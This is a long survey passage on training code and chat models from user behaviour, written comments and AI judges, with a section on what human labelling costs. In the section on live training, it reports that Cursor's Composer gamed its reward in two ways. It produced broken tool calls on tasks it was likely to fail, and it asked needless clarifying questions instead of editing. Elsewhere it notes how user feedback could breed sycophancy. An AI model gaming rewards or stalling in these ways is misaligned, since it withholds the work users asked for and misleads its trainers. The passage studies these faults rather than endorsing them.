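Perhaps for this reason, Microsoft uses the behaviour indirectly. An AI grader decides whether each suggestion passes, and the company revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its decisions would better match users' recorded acceptances and rejections. This reduced false negatives by 8.4 percent and false positives by 1.1 percent. *Mellum* (2025) describes how JetBrains applied DPO to its own completion model using pairs of suggestions scored by a language model, with no feedback from users. Published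 research has mostly used rewards based on existing code, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field.

In an earlier example of training on behaviour, the coding company Augment trained a reward model on changes that programmers made to their code (Dong, 2024, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*). Dong claims that the method improved accuracy on an internal benchmark about as much as doubling the model's size. The data came from Augment's own staff and from users who had opted in.

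### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer asks for a change in words, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated projects, but a simulation reproduces a computer much better than it reproduces the person giving the instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company added training on live use:

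1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change the model's parameters and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

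A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day. As a result, nearly all the data comes from the current model. The signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

In a live test of Composer 1.5, a predecessor of Composer 2.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The first two gains are small. For example, if 80 percent of edits had remained before and the 2.28 percent change is relative, about 82 percent would remain after it.

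Cursor has not published Composer's full reward, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how the company measures similar outcomes when it tests the software around its models. Its "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's code changes still present after a fixed time. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the work succeeded. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, while pasting in an error report suggests that it failed.

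In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model offline on this second kind of signal. A language model labelled about 536,000 rounds of conversation between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. The team applied a version of KTO to the approved and rejected rounds, and trained the model to imitate the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model solved 59.8 percent of tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for a model that imitated every round. Giving the rejected rounds no weight made the imitating model worse, probably because failed attempts contain a lot of useful code.

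### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer had two ways to avoid negative rewards during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

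Discarding examples can change what a model learns. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken commands, so the model was never penalized for them. It was penalized for failed attempts with valid commands, which made those attempts less likely and could shift probability to broken commands. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken commands in the data as negative examples.

The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead. Some questions are useful, especially when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing however many it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, but did not publish the new formula.

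Both faults involve how the reward scores doing nothing. In Tab, a reward of 0 for showing no suggestion makes sense because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so an unnecessary question wastes their time, and a reward that doesn't account for this encourages the model to delay.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live use because real users want their work done. This is true only when users' frustration affects the reward. It had no effect when examples were discarded or when the model's questions went unpenalised, so engineers had to correct the reward themselves.

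### Compared with a thumb rating

| | Thumb rating | Accepting a Tab suggestion | Keeping an agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant | Every suggestion shown | Potentially every edit |
| Delay | Usually soon after reading | Seconds | Usually within an hour for Composer |
| Ambiguity | No reason given | A rejection may reflect poor timing or the user's typing speed | A user may delete good code after a change of plan |
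| Closeness to usefulness | The user liked the answer | The user expected the code to help | The code survived some use |

The greatest advantage of this signal is its frequency. Nearly everyone who sees a suggestion accepts or rejects it, so the data are much less dominated by the few people who choose to leave ratings. The signal also doesn't interrupt anyone, whereas Dong considers the side-by-side choices that some chatbots offer too disruptive for programming.

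People still accept code by different standards. Cursor found that junior developers accept more suggestions from Tab, while senior developers accept more code from agents. A model trained on feedback from both groups will therefore learn partly from who uses each feature. Feedback will also take longer to arrive as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect it to come every few hours or less often, but to be clearer because users will judge a finished result.

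Code suits this kind of training because mistakes often show up quickly, for example when a program fails to run or fails its tests. The person who accepted the code usually has to repair it, and deleting it leaves a record. Security flaws and untidy design can stay hidden much longer, so code that remains after an hour may still be bad. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code, but leaves open whether such high acceptance brings lasting gains in productivity and quality.

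Personal advice rarely gets such a test. If someone sends their manager an angry email exactly as a chatbot drafted it, the software records complete acceptance. Any damage happens outside the product, and the user has no edit to undo. When simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment went ahead with something harmful, a reward for following advice would also have counted that as a success.

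## Learning from written comments and follow-up messages, 2019–2026

When a user presses thumbs-down on the 120-word email, training makes the whole email less probable, including the greeting and date, which were fine. If the user also writes "too long", the developer knows what to change and in which direction. It is hard to turn this comment into something a training algorithm can use. Researchers have trained models to predict the comment, to imitate an answer rewritten in response to it, and to reassess the original answer token by token.

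### A chatbot that asked for corrections

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk. After each user message, a classifier estimated the probability that the user was satisfied. If it fell below 50 percent, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said and stored the reply.

The users were crowd workers. In a sample of 200 of their corrections, 53 percent were sentences the bot could have used word for word, and another 24.5 percent contained such a sentence. The rest were instructions, such as telling the bot to answer the question about having children, or lists of options. The researchers left the corrections unedited and trained the bot to predict them from the conversation so far, alongside its main task of choosing a reply. To predict that someone will say "tell me what your favorite breakfast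 food is", the bot has to infer that the conversation called for a breakfast food, which also helps it choose a reply.

When the user seemed satisfied, the bot treated the user's message as an example to imitate. This suits small talk, where both sides do the same thing, but an assistant trained this way would learn to make requests, such as asking for an email, instead of fulfilling them.

The researchers measured how often the bot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation scored 30.3 percent, and 39.7 percent after they added 60,000 corrections and 60,000 messages from satisfied users. When the bot started with 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised its score only from 44.7 to 46.3 percent. On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Choosing among 20 candidates is an easy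 test, and with 10,000 candidates, the bot that started with 20,000 examples improved from 0.8 to 2 percent.

The experiment also showed that users' reactions reveal mistakes better than the model's uncertainty does. After 1,000 labelled examples, the satisfaction classifier caught 84 percent of the bad turns, and 84 percent of the turns it flagged were bad. Asking for help whenever the bot was unsure of its reply caught nearly all the bad turns, but only 39 percent of the turns flagged this way were bad.

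### BlenderBot 3x used the menu but not the comments

Four years later, Meta had real users who could write comments, but Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x only on the thumbs ratings and the reasons that users picked from a menu. Complaints with a specific reason were more likely to be ones that other people shared. Raters thought that 38 percent of the messages users had marked "off topic" were good, compared with 53 percent of those marked "nonsensical" and 71 percent of those marked "other".

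The researchers used a reward model to label the bot's past messages as good or bad. They trained the new model to imitate the good messages. For the bad ones, they used the Cringe loss, which makes each token less probable relative to another token to which the model assigns a high probability at that point.

Training on a reward model's labels for all the messages improved the bot more than training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter version, the reward model rated 83.3 percent of the original bot's replies as good. Training directly on users' ratings raised this to 85.1 percent, while using a reward model that had learned from the same ratings to label all the messages raised it to 89.5 percent. Adding raters' judgements and a second round of training brought it to 94.5 percent. These scores are partly circular, because a reward model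 also supplied the training labels. In a human evaluation of the full-size models, however, 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies were judged good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. That improvement came from raters' judgements as well as users' feedback.

### Training on the rewritten answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used the written comments themselves in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A person comments on the model's answer, the model uses the comment to rewrite the answer, and the model is then trained to imitate the best rewrite. The training prompt leaves out the comment, so the model has to learn to write the better version at the first attempt. For the email, the training example would be the original request followed by a 48-word draft.

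The researchers tested this method by having GPT-3 write summaries. Training on the rewrites worked better than training on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were better. They suggest that a model can imitate its own rewrites more closely than human writing. When they combined the method with good-or-bad ratings, GPT-3's summaries were roughly as good as human ones.

The method needs a model that can follow a comment. Only models with 175 billion parameters followed comments accurately on the word-removal test, but Qwen3-8B's repairs of planted errors show that much smaller models can now do it.

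### What people write after an answer

Scheurer and colleagues used comments written for training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for comments in ordinary conversations. They used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
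|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

About 36 percent of messages after the opening request contained feedback on an earlier answer. After the fifth turn, the share was 83 percent. Written feedback is therefore far more common than thumbs or hearts, but there were 21 complaints or refinements for every message of praise. Jin and colleagues think praise is rare because satisfied users often just leave.

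The feedback category is broad. It includes a user who asked for 20 summer-camp themes and then for 20 more creative ones, which may be a criticism of the first list or a wish for a longer one. Automatic sorting is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, against their own careful labels for 108 conversations. Only 61 percent of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback. GPT-4o may do better, but the figure of 26.51 percent is not accurate to two decimal places.

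### Comparing the rewrite with the original

Jin and colleagues turned these messages into training data for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in five steps:

1. They found a message that gave feedback on an answer.
2. Llama rewrote the answer using that message.
3. Llama also summarised, in up to five points, what the same user seemed to prefer across all their conversations.
4. A reward model scored both answers in the light of this summary, and the researchers discarded the pair if the rewrite scored lower.
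5. They trained Llama with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the summary in the prompt.

The summary helps when users differ on what counts as "too long." Of 5,000 users, 36 percent preferred concise answers and 50 percent preferred expansive ones, so a model that learned one length for everybody would disappoint a large group. With the summary in the prompt, the model can learn to write short emails for people who prefer them.

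To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers replaced them with answers that Llama generated from the surrounding conversation. The users' complaints in the training data therefore refer to answers that are no longer there. If ChatGPT wrote 120 words and Llama's replacement has 45, a user's complaint that the answer is "too long" no longer makes sense.

This may be one reason filtering mattered so much. In tests based on users' own preferences, training raised the model's score by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. Besides the check in step 4, the filters set a minimum length of 1,878 for the rejected answer, on the theory that vague requests tend to get short replies. The 120-word email would be too short whether the unit is characters or tokens.

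An important control was a model trained the same way on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing the user's comment. The table's second column shows how often OpenAI's o3, acting as the user, preferred each model's answer to ChatGPT's original. The other two columns show the scores GPT-4 Turbo gave each model on standard tests of following instructions.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
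|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Trained on new answers written without the comment | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites that used the comment | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

In the first test, training on fresh answers accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, and users' comments accounted for the other 5.7. On the standard tests, the comments added about one point or less. The comments helped more when the model also received a summary of the user's preferences while answering, with a gain of 7.6 points over the control. This is plausible, since many comments are about what one person wants.

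Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time. They did not compare the rewrite-trained model with the control, so this result does not show that the comments helped.

For requests that drew no comment, Jin and colleagues generated 64 drafts and had the reward model use the user's summary to pick the best and the worst. This method scored 61.0 percent on matching users' preferences, compared with 52.7 percent for a generic reward. The two were nearly equal on AlpacaEval, at 77.9 and 77.0 percent.

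### Pointing at the wrong step

The same researchers tested whether vague criticism can improve reasoning. No public dataset contains real users correcting a chatbot's mathematics, so they simulated the corrections. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and generated remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The remarks never included the right answer. They then had Llama rewrite the solutions and trained it on the pairs of original and rewritten solutions.

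The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, with gains on all four. Although it had trained only on mathematics, its accuracy on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 26.3 to 33.1 percent.

The simulated users were much better critics than most real ones. They always found the first wrong step because annotators had already marked it, but someone asking a chatbot for help with a problem often cannot tell where the solution fails. For this test, Jin and colleagues also report no control in which Llama rewrote the solutions without the remarks, so it is unclear how much the remarks contributed.

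### Scoring the old answer again

Rewriting produces a whole new answer, which may differ from the old one in ways the user never asked for. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by keeping the old answer. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how probable each token of its original answer would have been had it known what the user would say. The signal for token i is

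A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

- x is the conversation up to and including the request.
- y_i is the token at position i in the answer, and y_<i is everything before it in that answer.
- o is the user's next message.
- π is the probability that the model gives to the token.

A_i is positive when the token looks better in hindsight and negative when it looks worse. Training uses the same kind of policy gradient as Cursor Tab, with A_i in place of the reward, so each token has its own score. The researchers call this self-distillation. Distillation normally means training a model to copy a stronger one, and here the stronger one is the same model with the user's reply in its prompt.

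In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability at first | Probability given the user's reply | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
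| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because the model should have stopped before it. The words after "YES, water" are penalized little because they were almost inevitable by then. Training makes "YES" slightly more probable and the comma much less probable, so the model becomes more likely to end its answer after "YES". A thumbs-down would have made "YES" less probable too.

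If the user changes the subject, their reply should hardly affect the probabilities, and the model should learn almost nothing from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern when they checked 24 conversations by eye. When a user responded to a draft email with a multiplication problem, the scores were close to zero throughout.

They also offer a theoretical justification. If users reply in a way that reflects how much they value the answer, and the model updates on the reply as a perfect statistician would, then the average score of a whole answer equals its value to the user minus a correction term. Unlike the Z(x) that cancels in DPO, this term depends on the answer, so a higher score does not always mean a more valuable answer. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

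### Results from 14,000 conversations

The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. These contained about 50,000 replies. For comparison, they also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better. The version of Arena-Hard used here is newer than the one Jin and colleagues used.

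| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| After selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| After selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

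The larger model improved on every test when trained on the selected conversations. With random ones, its gains roughly halved on the first two tests and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3 7B, mostly gained a point or less. The scores have no reported margins of error, so the smallest changes may be noise.

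Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers from the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers does not explain the gains. The method is meant for answers that the model wrote itself, so it is encouraging that it worked at all on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

It also adapted quickly to individual tastes. After 50 exchanges, a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model changed its style to match. But this user commented on style after every answer, and the same model that simulated the user also judged the results.

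A model that learns from hindsight will also learn from users who are wrong. If a user writes "No, that's wrong" after a correct answer, a sycophantic model may assign that answer a lower probability in hindsight, and training would then make the model less likely to give it to anyone. A user who objects to a safety warning could likewise teach the model to omit it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmful signals from good ones.

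### Why the form of the comment matters

User comments are short, which may limit what self-distillation can learn from them. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 282 mathematics problems in three ways. Two used self-distillation, in which the model was given either a correct solution or a critique when it rescored its answers. The critique copied the correct steps of the model's own attempt word for word and replaced the wrong one. The third used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer.

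| Feedback | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| A correct solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| A step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

A correct solution worked less well than the critique because it usually solved the problem differently from the model's attempt. Given that solution, the model assigned lower probabilities to nearly every token of its attempt, including the correct steps. The critique lowered the probabilities only around the mistake.

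The scores of correct steps again fell when the feedback said a step was correct without copying it. Real users rarely quote the parts they liked. Someone who writes "too long" does not add that the greeting and the date should stay, so training may still penalize those parts somewhat.

The evidence is limited. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best result during training, which inflates all three scores. A much larger model with access to the correct solution wrote the critiques, and few users could write comparable ones.

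### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues doubt that ordinary complaints are worth using for training. In each version of their experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. The first version used random requests. The second used requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, but GPT-4o-mini did not see the complaints. In the third, it saw them and rewrote the answers to address them. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are about five times as long on average. These are the scores for training on WildChat.

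| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones. Mistral scored 20 points lower on WildBench than the version that had not used them. Training on conversations from another site, LMSYS, gave similar results, except that the complaints did not help Mistral on MT-Bench.

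Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state explicitly what the user wants. A model trained on rewrites learns to infer preferences that the request did not mention, because it is trained without the complaint that prompted each change. This helps with vague requests but is harmful with precise ones. In the email example, a model that has learned to shorten every email may do so even when the user asked for 300 words.

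Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but the answers are graded badly. Both of their models resolved more real complaints when they could see them. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89 percent instead of 70, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53 percent instead of 26. Yet an AI judge preferred the answers Gemini wrote without seeing the complaint 55 percent of the time and the answers it wrote after seeing it 33 percent of the time, with the rest ties.

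When only the version written with the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge picked that version in only 34 percent of cases for Gemini and 54 percent for Qwen. The paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to prefer polished answers. A model that isn't given a complaint tends to improve an answer's tone and layout, and the judge rewards those changes even if the fault remains.

The researchers' case is strong for planted errors, because they knew what a correct repair looked like and human checks agreed closely with the automatic verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The judge chose correctly in 81 percent of Qwen's cases but only 55 percent of Gemini's, so the bias depends heavily on how hard the error is to spot.

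For 63 real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. If the person and the program each considered 80 percent of the complaints resolved, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 76 percent of the time. Because it is so unclear which complaints were resolved, some of the judge's supposed mistakes may have been correct choices, and the figures of 89 and 53 percent are uncertain too.

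The check's design also favours feedback, because it tests whether the new answer deals with the complaint, and only one of the two versions was written with the complaint in view. Dealing with a complaint does not always improve the answer, because the user may be mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reduced this problem by removing complaints that would not apply to other users, but their instructions gave "Make it shorter" as an example of what to remove, so "Too long" might not have counted as useful feedback.

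Bad grading does not fully account for Liu and colleagues' results. The same grader, GPT-4, scored both benchmarks and found an improvement on one. Grader bias could produce this split if it were worse on difficult questions, and some evidence supports that. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's repairs, it chose correctly 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72 percent for errors it could fix only with feedback. But Liu and colleagues also compared the rewritten answers directly with fresh ones, using a reward model. Without the complaint in its input, the model rated the rewrite higher 19 percent of the time on LMSYS and 9 percent on WildChat. With the complaint included, the figures rose to only 48 and 44 percent.

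The two groups also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, but they expect comments that help repair one answer to help in training as well. Liu and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to new questions from other people, which is a harder test. Jin and colleagues' control fits both findings, since comments helped most when the test accounted for what the individual user wanted and added almost nothing on general benchmarks. AI judges graded those benchmarks too, so they could have missed a benefit that only a careful human reader would notice.

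## What the human judgements cost, 2022–2026

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison costs from $1 to more than $10 when a paid rater makes it, and less than a cent when a language model does. Users give their judgements for free, but a company needs a product with many users to collect enough of them, and it has to pay staff to filter and check them. User feedback therefore lowers training costs for only a few kinds of company.

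### Paid raters

The price of a human judgement depends mostly on how long it takes and who gives it. In the 2017 Atari experiments, raters compared two short clips in a few seconds, and 5,500 comparisons cost about $36, or less than a cent each. Text takes longer to compare, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a person's comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67. The estimate uses Google Cloud's labelling price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for the post and both summaries. It leaves out the cost of training raters and any premium for expertise.

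Expert judgements can carry a large premium. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. At that rate, a 15-minute comparison of two contracts would cost $100 before the recruiter's fee.

Published prices for written example answers are rare. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, follows a writer who was drawn by an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour and found work through Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Each task on her first project took several hours and involved writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for grading other answers. At three hours and $45 an hour, one task would cost $135 in pay. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*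 (2026), so the customer might pay about $200 per task. This estimate is rough because the Phoenix article does not give her actual rate.

At these prices, the 12,725 written answers that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT would cost about $127,000 at $10 each and $1.3 million at $100 each. Their 33,207 rankings would cost between $33,000 and $332,000 at Lambert's prices for 2026, or more if raters charged extra for ranking nine answers instead of two.

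OpenAI saved money by having only one person judge most comparisons. Using three raters for each would have tripled the bill. If each rater picks the more popular answer 84 percent of the time, as estimated earlier from how often the raters agreed, a majority of three would pick it 93 percent of the time, cutting the share of wrong labels from 16 to 7 percent. The same money could instead have paid for single judgements on three times as many comparisons.

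Meta collected more than one million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, estimates that one million comparisons cost $300,000 to $670,000, using the estimate by Lee and colleagues as the upper limit. This range is probably too low because it excludes project management and quality control. At Lambert's prices, one million comparisons would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

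### Judgements that nobody can use

The price per judgement understates the cost because buyers throw some of the data away. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early batches, he says, have the most waste, while the buyer and the supplier are still working out the instructions. Buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training software is not ready by then must still accept and pay for the remaining batches. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never influenced a finished model.

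Comparisons also go out of date, because they are most useful when they cover answers from the current model or a similar one. A developer therefore has to buy more as the model changes. For example, Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Written answers stay useful longer, because supervised fine-tuning does not depend on which model's mistakes the raters saw.

Some suppliers deliver bad data. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several subcontractors until the price had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan (22 to 44 cents) per item. About 5 percent of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. These tests add to the cost of every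 judgement the buyer keeps.

### What laboratories spend on human data

AI companies rarely publish their spending on human data, so most of the evidence comes from their suppliers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About $560 million (91 percent) came from companies that build foundation models. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October.

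Estimates for the whole industry are less certain. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article, cites rough guesses by investors and insiders that laboratories spent more than $10 billion that year, and that about five companies accounted for most of it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* report that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

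Only part of this money pays for judgements of answers. Laboratories increasingly pay for tasks, simulated workplaces and programs that check whether a model has succeeded. The totals are therefore an upper limit on RLHF spending, and the actual amount is probably much lower.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI and compared it with the computing costs of six leading models. But the revenue covers everything the labelling companies' customers bought, while the computing costs cover only each model's final training run, not experiments or failed attempts.

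A broader count of computing costs could reverse the result. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. If five companies had split the whole $10 billion for human data equally, each would have spent $2 billion. The real shares are unknown, but human data probably cost Anthropic less than computing that year.

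Zhu and Kang's argument that data costs more than computing is stronger for small projects. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that an expert would charge $100 per example, which makes the data 167 times as expensive as the computing. Their conclusion would hold even if that price were far too high, because the data would cost more than the computing at any price above 60 cents per example.

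### AI models as judges

Lee and colleagues compared human judgements with AI feedback. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, choose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model on its choices. PaLM 2 tended to favour an answer because of its position, so it judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the two judgements together would have cost about $0.06, roughly a tenth of the price of a human judgement, with an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation each time.

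They then used each kind of feedback to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and people judged the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated price per comparison | $0.06 | $0.67 |
| Summaries preferred to those of the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the supervised model | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |
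| Reward model's accuracy on summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy on helpful answers | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The AI-trained reward models were worse than human-trained ones at predicting human choices, yet the policies trained with them were about as good on two tasks and better on the third. This is possible because a reward model can misjudge many close comparisons and still improve the policy. The experiment covered only short summaries and simple conversations, so it doesn't show that AI feedback can replace experts on harder work.

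Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model and having a language model score every answer during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74 percent of the time. This method saves the work of building a reward model but requires many more judgements. Each InstructGPT policy wrote 256,000 answers in training, and scoring them at a cent each would cost $2,560.

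Prices have fallen since then. The same two readings and explanations would cost about 0.7 cents at the rates Cursor charges for the fast mode of Composer 2.5, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cost rises to 6.5 cents, slightly more than Lee and colleagues estimated for 2023.

### Correcting a biased judge

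Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. A million comparisons from an AI judge biased toward long emails will therefore train the policy to write long emails.

Adding some human comparisons does not solve this. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the supervised model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when the reward model was trained on human comparisons alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

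Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human comparisons to measure the judge's bias instead. Their version of DPO works in three steps:

1. It calculates the ordinary DPO loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs.
2. An AI judge also labels the smaller set of pairs that people have judged. The method calculates the loss on this set twice, once with the AI labels and once with the human ones.
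3. It subtracts the difference between those two losses from the loss in step 1, and trains the policy on the result.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI judge picks the longer email in 68 percent of 100,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, the judge picks the longer email 70 percent of the time and people pick it 55 percent of the time. The judge's bias is about 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 53 percent.

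Collecting 1,000 human comparisons at $1 each and 100,000 AI comparisons at a cent each costs about $2,000, while 100,000 human comparisons would cost $100,000. But the AI labels add much precision only when the AI judge agrees closely with people. If they disagree on a quarter of the 1,000 pairs, the corrected estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,090 human comparisons. If they disagree on 10 percent, equally often in each direction, it is as precise as one from about 2,500.

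The correction is also harder when the human-judged answers came from a different model. The method then gives more weight to pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled answers would have been more likely to write. Small differences multiply over a long answer, so if that model makes each token 2 percent more probable than the other model did, a pair of 160-token emails gets about 565 times the weight, and one human mistake could distort the whole result. Buying judgements on the current model's answers avoids this.

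Xia and colleagues tested their methods on writing with a given sentiment, summaries and short conversations. The results came close to those from training on fully human-labelled data, although some tests used another model in place of people.

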